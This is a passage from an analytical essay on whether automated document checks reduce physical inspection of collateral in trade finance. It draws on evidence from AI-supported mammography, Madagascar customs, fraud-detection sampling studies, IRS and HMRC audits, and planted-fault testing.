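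*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women. An important measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening finds nothing and before the next is due.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
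| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The confidence interval runs from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, which is below that limit, though the difference in interval cancers could be chance. The higher detection rate was statistically significant. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that screening found 29% more cancers and that radiologists had 44% less reading.

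The figures imply that only seven or eight in every 1,000 women had cancer, so people can use AI to find rare targets without becoming careless enough to cancel out its benefits. The trial did not test whether the radiologists would read less accurately if the AI were later removed.

### Customs inspectors in Madagascar

Customs inspection is closer to trade finance because importers have a reason to lie and inspectors can open containers. *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?* (Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues, 2020) examines what inspectors in Madagascar did when given better information before making their decisions.

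A company called GasyNet gave each import declaration a risk score. For about 5% of declarations, its specialists also wrote a report on what the goods should have cost, drawing on market prices, similar transactions and contacts in exporting countries. The researchers call this valuation advice. Riskier declarations were more likely to receive it, so simply comparing declarations with and without it would exaggerate its effect. The researchers instead compared declarations with the same risk score across ports and months in which GasyNet issued reports at different rates.

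By this method, valuation advice raised the share of declarations in which inspectors recorded fraud by 21.7 percentage points. Without advice, that share was 3.2%. The advice raised tax collection by 5.2%, or about $441 a declaration, and cost roughly $250. It also made inspectors more likely to scan the containers, by 10.3 points in the study's summary and 13.2 in its detailed results.

These estimates assume that the supply of reports did not affect inspectors in some other way. Chalendard and colleagues checked this by accounting for inspectors' workloads and other factors, and got similar results.

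They also ran a randomised experiment for 14 weeks from October 2018. The customs service's risk unit wrote detailed comments on randomly chosen high-risk declarations. For another group of declarations, inspectors saw a message saying that auditors would review how they handled the declaration. The main results are for declarations without valuation advice.

| | Detailed comments (992 declarations) | Notice of monitoring (196 declarations) |
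|---|---|---|
| Containers scanned | Up 10.6 percentage points | Increased |
| Fraud recorded | Up 3.1 percentage points | No significant change |
| Tax collected | Up 1% | No significant change |

The comments also raised the share of declarations that inspectors moved to physical inspection by 11.7 percentage points, and clearance took about 27% longer. Only comments that cited a price, a weight or an earlier transaction significantly increased fraud findings. Vaguer comments still led to more scanning.

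Inspectors who knew that auditors were watching did more of the work that auditors could easily verify. The monitoring group was small, and the notices came during an election period and threatened no penalties, so stronger monitoring might have worked better. Still, a bank that audits only whether visits took place could also get more visits without finding more problems.

Inspectors also made less use of the information when more money was at stake. When an importer declared half of GasyNet's estimate of the goods' value, inspectors raised the declared value by about 22% if the potential tax was below $10,000, but by only about 10% if the tax was higher. The researchers suspect bribery.

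Computers did not prevent corruption either. The World Bank's *Five operational lessons from new research on corruption in customs* reports that IT staff helped steer certain brokers' declarations to inspectors who would overlook problems. Between 2015 and 2017, about 10% of taxable declarations at the main port went to inspectors in breach of the rules for random assignment. A bank that lets software assign its surveyors should therefore check who can change the assignments.

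The Madagascar study shows that information provided before an inspection can lead to more physical checking. It is not a clean test of automation, however, because specialists wrote the valuation advice and customs staff wrote the comments.

### What separates the good results from the bad

The Swedish software examined the same mammograms as the radiologists, so a low risk score was evidence about what a second radiologist might find. Document software examines papers, not the metal a surveyor would examine, so a pass is a much weaker reason to skip the surveyor's inspection.

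In Sweden, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. If a bank automates document examination and stops sending surveyors, nobody looks at the aluminium. A closer equivalent to the Swedish system would be software that reads X-ray images of all 400 containers and chooses which ones a second person should examine.

Advice seems to help most when it gives people something specific to look for. A loan officer learns little from the label "high risk". If the warning says that a warehouse can hold 8,000 tonnes and its receipts add up to 10,000, a surveyor has a number to check, much as the more specific comments gave customs inspectors in Madagascar something to look for.

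People also need a reason to act on what they find. Mortgage lenders could sell the bad loans, and some customs inspectors could profit from ignoring fraud. Radiologists had no comparable reason to overlook a cancer. Trade finance lenders face pressures closer to those on mortgage lenders, especially when an insurer or another investor expects to bear the loss.

Finally, someone has to find out what the checks missed. The Swedish researchers did this by waiting two years and counting the cancers that appeared after screening. A trade lender may never learn of a missed fraud if the borrower repays, so it can go on believing that fewer inspections did no harm.

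These conditions are a judgement based on studies that differ in many other ways, and no experiment has compared the conditions directly. They also don't explain every result. The Polish and Norwegian doctors used AI for the same task, but only the Polish study found a decline, and it is unclear why.

### How far these settings are from a warehouse

| Setting | What resembles a warehouse visit | What is different |
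|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | A person decides whether to look beyond a machine's advice | The person and the AI judge the same applicant at a desk |
| Colonoscopy | A skilled person searches something physical | The AI sees the same picture, and no one has hidden the growths |
| Mammography | Problems are rare and costly to miss | A person still reads every image, and the patient is not trying to deceive anyone |
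| Mortgages | A lender can save money by learning less about the borrower and collateral | Loan sales caused the change, and the data contain no record of visits |
| Madagascar customs | Importers may lie, and inspectors can open containers | Inspectors collect tax for the state, and most recorded fraud concerned prices |

Of these settings, Madagascar is the closest to a warehouse visit, but the two still differ. About 67% of recorded customs fraud there involved understated values, which a physical inspection does not readily reveal. Another 27% involved understated quantities, which are much easier to find by opening a container. A lender usually worries instead that the borrower has overstated the quantity or value.

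The medical studies are less comparable to trade finance because whether a patient has a tumour does not depend on how many readers check her mammogram. But a trader who learns which warehouses inspectors no longer visit can record the missing metal as stored there, so a cut in inspections that looks safe in the first year may become dangerous later.

None of these studies measured how often lenders physically inspected goods before and after automating their document checks. Choi and colleagues did not follow the bank's later lending, and the published summary of the Singapore supervisor's 2024 review does not compare banks with and without automation. The claim that automated document checks reduce physical inspection in trade finance is therefore still an inference from other fields.

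A large bank could use its own records to test how automated checks affect human inspection. If its offices got the software at different times, the bank could compare inspections of similar loans before and after each office got it, with offices still waiting for it as a control group. The bank would need to exclude certificates that borrowers supplied and account for changes in its mix of lending.

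## Choosing which goods to inspect

Suppose a lender finances 1,000 lots of goods a year and can inspect only 100 of them. It could use software to pick the riskiest. Customs services are also short of inspectors. *GraphFC* (Singh, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) cites figures from 90 countries, about 40% of which physically inspect less than 5% of declared shipments.

### How a targeted system stops learning

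The software scores each of the 1,000 lots using features such as the commodity, the warehouse and the borrower's history. Inspectors visit the 100 lots with the highest scores and check whether the goods match the documents. The lender then retrains the software on those 100 results, with none from the other 900 lots, and uses it to score next year's lots.

Suppose the lender's past frauds all involved aluminium in small warehouses. A trader now starts storing steel labelled as nickel in a large, well-known warehouse, and 20 of the lender's 1,000 lots are false in this way. The software has no record of problems with nickel there, so it gives these lots low scores, and the inspectors check aluminium instead. None of the year's 100 inspections covers the false nickel, so the scores stay low and the same thing happens the next year. If the software counts uninspected lots as honest, it also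 treats the 20 false lots as evidence that nickel is safe.

Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, draw on their work at Booking.com to describe a similar loop in online retail. They point out that when a system automatically blocks a suspicious purchase, nobody confirms whether it was fraudulent. Likewise, a lender that refuses every loan the software flags, without sending an inspector, won't find out which of the traders it refused were honest. Tax and colleagues also note that fraudsters occasionally retry old methods to see whether the system still catches them.

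The lender can break the loop by choosing some lots at random. With targeting alone, it has no chance of finding the false nickel. If ten of its 100 visits go to random lots among those the software passed over, it has about a 20% chance of finding some of it in a year, and about 50% over three years.

### A model that stays wrong

Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, study the same problem for insurers, who must choose which claims to investigate. They call a way of choosing claims "consistent" if the insurer's beliefs about what predicts fraud converge on the truth as it investigates more claims.

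In the main simulation, each claim has two characteristics, measured from 0 to 1. The probability of fraud rises with a weighted sum of the two, and both true weights are 1. The insurer starts with a best guess that the weights are 2 and 1, investigates 1,000 claims one at a time, and updates its beliefs after each.

An insurer that always investigated the claims most likely to be fraudulent kept picking ones that measured 1 on both characteristics. From these claims, it could learn that the two weights add up to 2, but not what each weight is. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 would fit the evidence as well as the true weights of 1 each, but the insurer would then put the chance of fraud at 82% for a claim with only the first characteristic and 62% for a claim with only the second, when the true figure for both is 73%. It would never correct the mistake, because it never investigates such claims. In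 the simulation, its estimates did settle on wrong values.

The alternative was to pick claims at random, with each claim's chance of being picked proportional to its predicted chance of fraud. The insurer still investigated suspicious claims more often, but it saw enough variety for its estimates to approach the true weights.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The link between the characteristics and fraud has a known mathematical form and does not change.
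- Whether one claim is fraudulent does not depend on earlier claims.
- The insurer chooses claims using only what it has already learned.
- Claims with every combination of characteristics are available to investigate.
- An investigation reveals the truth.

Under these assumptions, Revelas and colleagues prove that the insurer can update its model as if it had picked the claims at random. They conjecture, but do not prove, that random selection leads to the truth under a certain condition, roughly that the investigated claims keep varying enough to separate the effects of the characteristics. The simulations support this conjecture.

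The first assumption does not hold in trade finance, because fraudsters change their methods. In the simulation, every claim also had between a 50% and an 88% chance of being fraudulent, so proportional selection reached claims of every kind. If a lender's software gives one lot a 20% chance of being false and another 0.01%, proportional selection favours the first by 2,000 to one, which is almost the same as pure targeting. A lender using this method should therefore also give every lot some minimum chance of a visit.

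### Experiments with customs records

The best evidence on mixing targeted and random inspection comes from African customs services that had inspected nearly all their imports, so their records showed which shipments were fraudulent. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) uses those records to replay several years of trade as if inspectors had checked only 10% of shipments, retraining the software every week.

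In one version, all the inspections went to the shipments with the highest scores. In the other, 90% did, and the remaining 10%, or only 1% of all imports, went to shipments chosen at random. The last two columns of the table give the extra tax collected as a share of what a perfect choice of shipments would have raised.

| Country | Imports in the data | Fraud rate | All targeted | 90% targeted, 10% random |
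|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.42 million | 1.6% | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 1.93 million | 4.1% | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 4.17 million | 8.2% | 15.6% | 56.7% |

In country T, trade patterns shifted over the five years studied, but the fully targeted system kept inspecting the same companies. It inspected about 411,000 shipments from only 1,392 importers, and about 12% of those shipments were fraudulent. A system that mixed targeted and exploratory inspections found fraud in about 28% of shipments with the same number of inspections. The exploratory inspections found fraud only about 6% of the time, so they contributed little to the higher rate directly. They helped mainly by providing data that the software used to target other shipments.

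One importer in country T had made 59 shipments since January 2015, eight of them fraudulent, without any inspection. In August 2017 an exploratory inspection caught a fraud, and the retrained software then caught others by the same importer, but the fully targeted system caught none of them.

Random inspection does not always help. In *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021) added a fourth country, C, used different scoring software and varied the share of inspections chosen at random from zero to 100%. The best share was 10% in country T and 20% in C, but zero in M and N. The small gains that Kim and colleagues found in M and N disappeared with the different software, so the true effect there is probably close to zero.

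The best share of random inspections also changed over time. In country C, pure targeting did best until 2018, when trade patterns shifted and a 20% share overtook it. Mai and colleagues built a system that adjusts the share as it goes. In country T, it collected 13.2% of the available revenue from new importers, compared with 1.1% for pure targeting. In country M, where exploration was unnecessary, it collected 89% of the possible revenue over the last six months, while pure targeting collected 97%.

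*Computer-Assisted Fraud Detection, From Active Learning to Reward Maximization* (Marfaing and Garcia, 2018) found no benefit from exploration on three standard datasets, only one of which concerned fraud. Picking the most likely cases did about as well as the other methods. This is compatible with the customs results, because a fixed dataset contains no new kind of fraud to discover.

A trade lender has far fewer inspections to learn from than a customs service. Singh and colleagues found that two scoring models got much worse when the true answer was available for less than 30% of shipments, even in a dataset of about 2 million. If one lot in 1,000 is false, a lender that makes 100 random visits a year will find about one fraud a decade, which is too few to retrain a model. For most lenders, random visits are more useful for measuring how much fraud there could be.

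### What a clean random sample proves

If a share *p* of the lots is false, the chance that *n* random visits find no false lot is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. If the share were higher, the visits would probably have found at least one false lot. For all but very small samples, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

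The costs below assume $5,000 a visit, as in the earlier inspection example.

| Random visits, none finding a false lot | 95% upper bound on the false share | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | $300,000 |
| 300 | 1% | $1.5 million |
| 600 | 0.5% | $3 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $15 million |

Even if 60 visits find no false lots, one lot in 20 could still be false. In the earlier example, inspection paid for itself if more than about 0.07% of lots were false. A lender would need about 4,300 clean visits, costing more than $21 million, to show that the share is lower. A single lender is unlikely to pay for this, but 20 banks that pooled their results would need only about 215 visits each.

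The bound covers only what an inspector can detect. If inspectors catch 90% of false lots, the bound after 600 clean visits rises from 0.5% to about 0.56%. The correction can be much larger. The IRS, the American tax authority, audits a random sample of returns to estimate how much tax people fail to report. According to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, allowing for what the auditors missed raised the estimate for individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion.

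The lender also has to draw the sample from a complete list of its lots and keep to that sample. If the warehouse says a chosen lot is behind other goods and offers a different one, the lender should record the chosen lot as unverified, because accepting the substitute would let the warehouse choose the sample.

### Sampling one borrower at a time

False lots tend to come from the same borrower. In the Access World nickel fraud, 83 of the 84 receipts that ANZ held were forged. A borrower who needs to raise a large sum on goods that don't exist has to falsify a large share of its lots, so inspecting a small sample of them can detect the fraud.

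If 30% of a borrower's lots are false, a lender that inspects ten lots at random has about a 97% chance of finding at least one false lot (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If its inspectors recognise only 90% of false lots, the chance is still about 96%.

| Share of the borrower's lots that are false | Chance that ten random visits include a false lot |
|---|---|
| 30% | 97% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 5% | 40% |
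| 1% | 10% |

Ten visits will usually miss a borrower who falsifies one lot in 20. But that borrower can do less damage than one who falsifies more. A lender that finds one false lot can stop lending and count everything else.

Now suppose the lender has 100 borrowers with 100 lots each, and one borrower has 30 false lots. Sixty random visits across all 10,000 lots have only about a 17% chance of finding a false one. Ten visits to that borrower's lots have a 97% chance, but the lender doesn't know which borrower it is. Ten visits to each borrower would take 1,000 visits, and 1,000 random visits across all the lots would do almost as well.

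Sampling by borrower can still be much cheaper. A borrower's lots are often in the same few warehouses, so a surveyor may be able to check ten in one or two trips. The lender can also start with the borrowers whose failure would cause it the largest losses. If ten borrowers account for half of its lending, inspecting 100 lots, ten from each borrower, will give it a 97% chance of catching any one of them that has falsified 30% of its lots. It can check the smaller borrowers over several years.

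The surveyor should give the borrower little notice before checking all the lots chosen for inspection, and should check them on the same day if the borrower could move goods between warehouses.

### The cost to honest traders

Most random visits will cost money and inconvenience honest traders without finding anything wrong. TIGTA (2025), the watchdog for American tax administration, similarly says that a high percentage of IRS audits end with no change to the tax owed, which wastes resources and burdens people who complied.

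*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) measures the cost of choosing a share of audits at random. It uses IRS research audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate choosing 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. "Bias" in the table is the average error in estimating how much tax all filers underpaid.

| Choice of returns | Extra tax found | Audits that found less than $200 | Bias |
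|---|---|---|---|
| All targeted | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% |
| About 10% random | $41.3 million | 38.3% | 6.1% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% |

Choosing all the returns to audit at random was very wasteful, but choosing a tenth of them at random reduced revenue by about 5%, which was within the margin of error. It added fewer than two fruitless audits per 100 and made the estimate of total underpayment much more accurate.

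Random selection did not raise revenue here, unlike in country T. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the targeted system's predictions were so imprecise that it selected a wide variety of returns anyway. Every version also started with two years of random audits, which a lender that has always targeted its inspections would not have.

For trade finance, these results are evidence for choosing a small share of inspections at random and against choosing most of them that way. A lender can reduce the burden on honest traders by paying for the inspections itself and inspecting goods in storage, where a visit doesn't hold up a ship. If every loan contract allows random inspection, being chosen does not imply suspicion.

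### Splitting a fixed budget

Suppose a lender finances 2,000 lots a year and has $1 million for inspections, enough for 200 visits. It could divide them like this:

| Visits | How the lender chooses | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | The highest scores, plus any lots with a specific warning | The best chance of catching familiar frauds |
| 60 | Ten random lots from each of six large borrowers | A 97% chance of catching any one of them with 30% of its lots false |
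| 40 | Random lots from the rest of the book | If none is false, an upper bound of about 7% after one year and 2.5% after three |

This split is a judgement that no experiment in trade finance has tested. The random share is 20%, the top of the range that worked best in the customs experiments, because 10% of a small budget pays for too few visits to measure much. The three-year bound assumes that the false share stays the same throughout. A lender has more reason to raise the random share if its customers and commodities change quickly, or if random visits find fraud in cases the software had rated safe.

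Lots from one borrower tend to be genuine or false together, so the 60 borrower visits show that six borrowers are probably sound but provide little evidence about the others. The lender should not add these visits to the 40 random ones and claim a clean sample of 100.

The 40 random visits can represent the rest of the book if the lender weights them correctly. If it draws them from 1,840 lots, each visit represents 46 lots. If one visit found a false lot, the lender would estimate about 46 false lots in the rest of the book, with a 95% confidence interval from one to about 240.

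A lender with more data could combine targeting and random selection in a single draw, as Henderson and colleagues did with tax returns. They grouped returns by predicted risk and drew more from the riskier groups, but left every return some chance of selection. To estimate total underpayment, they counted a return with a one-in-50 chance of selection 50 times and one with a one-in-two chance twice. They found $41.5 million this way, about as much as targeting with a 10% random share. Their estimate was unbiased in principle, but it varied about twice as much from run to run as one from a fully random sample.

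Someone outside the lending team should select the lots at random and keep a record of the selection, since staff can tamper with random selection, as they did at Madagascar's main port. The borrower should not learn which lots the lender has chosen until the surveyor is ready to inspect them.

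## How to tell that inspection is decaying

A lender that cuts back on inspections will probably report less fraud at first because it finds less. Its fraud figures can look best when the number of undiscovered frauds is growing fastest.

A simple model shows why. Suppose that *a* new false lots enter a lender's book each year, and that *S* false lots are hidden in it at any time. The lender finds them at a yearly rate *h*, so it finds *hS* of them a year, and the hidden stock changes each year by

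*a* − *hS*

The stock stops changing when *S* equals *a*/*h*. If 20 false lots arrive each year and *h* is 0.5, the stock settles at 40 and the lender finds 20 a year, as many as arrive.

Now the lender cuts its visits and *h* falls to 0.1. At first it finds only 4 false lots a year, while 20 still arrive. After *t* years the stock of hidden false lots is 200 − 160e^(−0.1*t*), which is about 103 after five years and approaches 200. As the stock grows, the number the lender finds each year slowly climbs back towards 20. Its fraud figures will then look the same as before the cut, even though five times as many false lots are hidden.

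Fraud could also fall for a good reason. Suppose the lender keeps inspecting as before, but only 4 new false lots arrive each year instead of 20.

| | Checks cut: found in the year | Checks cut: hidden at year-end | Fraud falls: found in the year | Fraud falls: hidden at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Year 1 | 5 | 55 | 17 | 27 |
| Year 2 | 6 | 69 | 12 | 20 |
| Year 3 | 8 | 81 | 9 | 15 |
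| Year 5 | 10 | 103 | 6 | 11 |

A lender finds fewer false lots when it cuts checking or when fraud falls. In the first year the two causes are easy to tell apart, because the number found drops at once after a cut in checking but gradually as fraud falls. By the third year the lender finds 8 or 9 false lots either way, but 81 stay hidden if checking was cut and 15 if fraud fell.

The model leaves out borrowers who quietly repay, whose false lots then leave the stock. If borrowers repay at a yearly rate of 0.5, the same cut reduces finds from 10 a year to 2, and finds recover only to about 3. The model also assumes that borrowers don't falsify more lots once they notice that visits have stopped.

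### The bezzle

In *The Great Crash, 1929*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith described an "inventory of undiscovered embezzlement" in a country's businesses and banks, which he called the bezzle. Years can pass before anyone discovers an embezzlement, and in the meantime the embezzler has the money and the victim does not feel any poorer. Similarly, a trader may have spent the loan while the bank still counts the missing aluminium as security.

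According to a review in The Spectator (1955), Galbraith thought that the bezzle swells in good times, when embezzlers run little risk of discovery before they can replace the money, and that a crash exposes it. In the model, a crash is a sudden rise in *h*. If prices fall five years after the cut and lenders all demand their goods, *h* might jump from 0.1 to 2. The lender would find about 100 false lots in the next year, up from 10 the year before. It could easily mistake this for a wave of new fraud, although only 20 new false lots had arrived.

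The hidden stock can also include honest mistakes. Kay (2015) credits the investor Charlie Munger with extending Galbraith's idea well beyond embezzlement. If a warehouse miscounts its metal and nobody checks, the bank is just as wrong about its collateral as if the trader had lied.

### Estimating what nobody has found

The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal gave researchers a way to estimate what share of corporate fraud goes undetected. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. After the collapse, these companies had new auditors, and investors and journalists examined them much more closely.

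*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compares Arthur Andersen's former clients, which came under extra scrutiny after the Enron scandal, with other companies. It measures how often misconduct that began before the scandal came to light in each group. If both groups were equally dishonest and the extra scrutiny exposed all the fraud at the former clients, the rate at other companies divided by the rate at former clients is the share of fraud that normally comes to light. The paper's best estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. The true share is probably lower, since the extra scrutiny must have missed some cases.

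The estimate would be too low if Andersen's clients had been more dishonest to begin with, but earlier studies found no sign of this. The estimate also depends on the definition of fraud. It is 33% when based partly on accounting restatements, which need not be fraudulent, and 47% for securities fraud in general.

When a surveyor or warehouse company loses its reputation, a lender could use the same method by re-inspecting everything that company certified. It could also pick borrowers at random for a full count, without waiting for such an event. Suppose it counts 100 borrowers this way and finds problems at 6% of them, while its ordinary checks find problems at 2% of the rest. The ordinary checks then probably catch no more than about a third of the problems, though the estimate would be rough with so few borrowers.

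### When the IRS cut its audits

Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says* reports that the IRS lost about 27% of its examination and collection staff between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025 and started 30% fewer audits of individuals. Revenue from audits fell 35%, from roughly $10 billion to $6.5 billion, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026).

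Audit revenue at the IRS fell slightly faster than the number of new audits of individuals. NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026) reports that the agency's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, told lawmakers the IRS was using technology to target its audits more efficiently. A bank that had cut its visits might give the same innocent explanation. If better targeting were the main change, however, each remaining audit should have brought in more.

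That is only a rough test, because audits can bring in money years after they start and the revenue also includes audits of businesses. The size of the drop also depends on the year used for comparison. Audit revenue had jumped by 41% in fiscal 2024, so the 2025 figure was only about 8% below the one for 2023.

Most of the change did not show in the IRS's total enforcement revenue, which fell by only 5% in fiscal 2025 and stayed above its 2023 level, largely because the agency had resumed sending automated collection notices. A bank could similarly hide a fall in warehouse visits by publishing one total for the losses that all its controls prevented.

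### Ten indicators and their innocent explanations

A lender can monitor how checks are done instead of waiting for frauds. Each change in the table could be a sign of decay, but it could also have a harmless cause.

| Warning sign | Who holds the data | Innocent explanation | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection coverage falls | The lender's loan and survey records | The lender now finances more invoices and less stored metal | Recalculate coverage with the earlier mix of loans |
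| The last visit was longer ago | The lender's collateral files | Independent sensors have replaced some repeat visits | Look only at sites without such sensors |
| Fewer visits are unannounced | Surveyors' emails and warehouse gate logs | More warehouses require appointments for safety | Look only at warehouses whose rules have not changed |
| Surveyors spend fewer hours on each visit | Surveyors' timesheets and invoices | Handheld scanners have made counting faster | Have a second team recount some lots by the old method |
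| Surveyors issue more certificates from records alone | The inspection company's job files | The lender ordered record checks in addition to visits | Compare the certificates with the orders, and count visits separately |
| Random visits contradict the documents less often | The lender's risk team | Borrowers have become more honest | Plant faults and see whether surveyors find them |
| Staff or surveyors catch fewer planted faults | Internal audit | This year's faults were harder | Repeat some of last year's faults with new names and numbers |
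| Staff overrule the software less often | The software's log | The software makes fewer mistakes | Have examiners read a random sample without seeing its results |
| More frauds come to light through defaults, fewer through the lender's checks | Fraud investigators, insurers and courts | Prices fell and exposed frauds the checks would have found later | Compare periods with similar price falls |
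| Frauds take longer to discover | Fraud investigators and courts | One investigation uncovered a batch of old frauds | Group the frauds by the year they began |

The lender does not hold all of this data. It should get the right to see timesheets, job files and software logs when it signs its contracts, because a surveyor who has been skimping on inspections will have little reason to hand them over later.

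### Counting visits properly

The lender should treat a lot as inspected only if someone visited the warehouse while the loan against that lot was outstanding. If surveyors visit every six months, a trader can borrow against a lot for 90 days and repay between two visits, so the lot goes uninspected even though surveyors visited the warehouse that year.

Interpreting coverage also requires knowing how long ago the last visit was. A bank that inspects all its long-term stock every January has 100% coverage for the year, but by December its evidence is 11 months old.

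The length of a visit limits how much a surveyor can have checked. If 10,000 tonnes of aluminium are in bundles of about a tonne and it takes 20 seconds to find and read each lot number, reading them all takes about 56 hours. In two hours, a surveyor can read at most 360, or 3.6% of them. That may be a good sample, but the certificate should say that only a sample was checked.

To find certificates issued from records alone, the lender can choose some at random and ask the surveyor for the weighing tickets, dated photographs and travel expense records. It should also ask the warehouse for its gate log. A surveyor could invent any one of the first three, but it is harder to make them all agree with a log that somebody else keeps.

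### Planting faults

In a planted test, the lender creates a fault on purpose and sees whether anyone finds it. Airports do this routinely with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. They also send people through with mock weapons, and in 2015 American screeners missed them in 67 of 70 undercover tests.

A lender could test its surveyors by arranging with a warehouse owner to label 20 bundles of steel as nickel, or to list a lot that is not there. To test its own staff, it could add a false application to the normal queue, with documents that all match and an invoice that the named buyer never received. Staff pass if they contact the buyer. Internal audit should keep a sealed list of the tests, make sure no money leaves the bank and warn any real company named in a test.

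Planted tests help estimate how many faults surveyors miss on random visits. Suppose surveyors find contradictions in 2 of every 100 random visits and catch 80% of planted faults. The true rate is about 2.5 in 100. If they still find 2 the next year but catch only 40% of planted faults, the true rate has doubled to about 5. This correction assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, but a trader with $10 million at stake may hide them better.

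Real inspectors can do far worse than 40%. In the Gujarat pollution study by Duflo and colleagues, auditors chosen and paid by the plants reported only about one in eight of the plants that exceeded the particle limit.

Small numbers of tests can mislead. If staff catch 18 of 20 planted faults one year and 13 of 20 the next, their inspection may not have worsened, because a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. Regular tests may also keep people alert by giving them more to find.

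### What the existing data show

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members every two years about frauds that people commit against their own employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases. The median fraud lasted 18 months before discovery in the 2016 edition, 16 months in 2018, 14 in 2020 and 12 in each edition since.

The survey includes only frauds that someone found, so the fall in median duration may not be an improvement. The median would also fall if the longest frauds stayed hidden, or if fraud were growing and more of it was recent. Duration is also slow to show decay. In the hidden-stock model, frauds found before the cut are two years old on average when the lender finds them. Five years after the cut, that average has risen to only 3.4 years, although it eventually approaches ten.

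The way these frauds are discovered has hardly changed. Tips exposed 42% of cases in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2022* and 43% in 2026, when internal audit exposed another 15%. Frauds exposed by surveillance had lasted a median of 6 months, compared with 24 months for those the victim learned of from the police. But the survey has no separate category for frauds discovered by counting goods, and a lender can't assume that its borrowers' frauds are discovered in the same way as employees' frauds.

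Governments report their container inspections to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency. Inspections rose from about 51,000 in 2022 to 77,688 in 2024, according to TT Club's *IMO container inspections leave room for improvement*. They rose again to 93,079 in 2025. Schuler reports that the share with deficiencies was 8.64% in 2017, 11.39% in 2024 and 10.36% in 2025.

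The share of inspected containers found to have problems is hard to interpret because countries differ in how they choose which containers to inspect. TT Club, a transport insurer, reports 2024 rates ranging from under 2% in Chile to 55% in the Netherlands. Suppose one country inspects 10,000 containers and finds problems in 2%, while another inspects 1,000 and finds problems in 55%. The combined rate is 6.8%. If the second country doubles its inspections and still finds problems in 55%, the combined rate rises to 10.8%, although the containers are no worse.

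The group of reporting countries also changes. Seven countries reported in 2024 and seven in 2025, but Sweden had replaced Canada. Even the date of the low point is uncertain, since Schuler dates a rate of about 6.5% to 2019 and The Maritime Executive's *High Rate of Safety Deficiencies Found in Cargo Inspection Reports* dates it to 2020. The IMO stopped publishing its annual summary in 2024, and the World Shipping Council took over. Industry groups had objected when the IMO was considering the change, according to Maritime Professional's *Cargo Integrity Group Wants IMO to Act on Container Inspection Data* (2024).

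Ship inspections are easier to interpret. Port officials detained about 70% more ships over five years while the number of inspections stayed flat, according to The Maritime Executive's *Preventable PSC Detentions are Increasing Across the Fleet*. More inspections therefore cannot explain the rise, though better targeting or stricter inspectors might.

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, audits a random sample of small companies. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2026) reports that the share of small businesses that under-declared their corporation tax rose from 20% in 2018–19 to 55% in 2022–23. The gross amount missing rose from £9.3 billion to £14.8 billion between 2020–21 and 2022–23, but HMRC recovered only about £0.1 billion in each of those years, so the recoveries alone would not have revealed the increase.

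This is the closest real example of the pattern in the model, but it does not show that HMRC's checks got worse. HMRC has recorded errors more completely since 2019–20, and it says it cannot separate the effect of this from changes in behaviour. Also, much of the unpaid tax comes from carelessness.

Neidle (2026), in *Cash is our preferred method of payment*, points out that HMRC audits only about 330 of some two million small companies a year. He estimates that between 28% and 72% of small companies' corporation tax goes unpaid. The audits also miss companies that have hidden from HMRC altogether, just as a random sample of a bank's recorded lots would miss any that staff had left off the list.

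The results also arrive late. HMRC has no audit data for the most recent two years, so it projects the figures. Its estimate of the share of all taxes left unpaid in 2022–23 rose from 4.8% in 2024 to 5.7% in 2025 and 6.6% in 2026, according to HMRC's *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026). A bank that tests its own lots can get an answer much sooner, because a surveyor's count of the metal does not take years.

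Large inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas publish revenue for divisions that include commodity inspection. An outsider could adjust that revenue for prices and compare it with the tonnage traded. But buyers and sellers pay for much of this work, and the divisions also do laboratory testing, so revenue could rise while lenders ordered fewer visits. The number of site visits that lenders order would be a better measure, and the inspection companies could publish it.

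Supervisors can see individual banks' files. The 2024 review by Singapore's supervisor found inconsistent site visits, but a single review can't show whether inspection is declining. To measure a trend, the supervisor would have to ask the same banks for the same counts again.

The American programme for licensed farm warehouses publishes yearly counts of physical examinations, which fell by about 10% between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025. Warehouses may have been examined less often, or there may have been fewer licensed warehouses to examine. Dividing the number of examinations by the number of warehouses would show whether the frequency fell. Even if it did, the examiners work for the government, so the decline is little evidence about banks that use document software.

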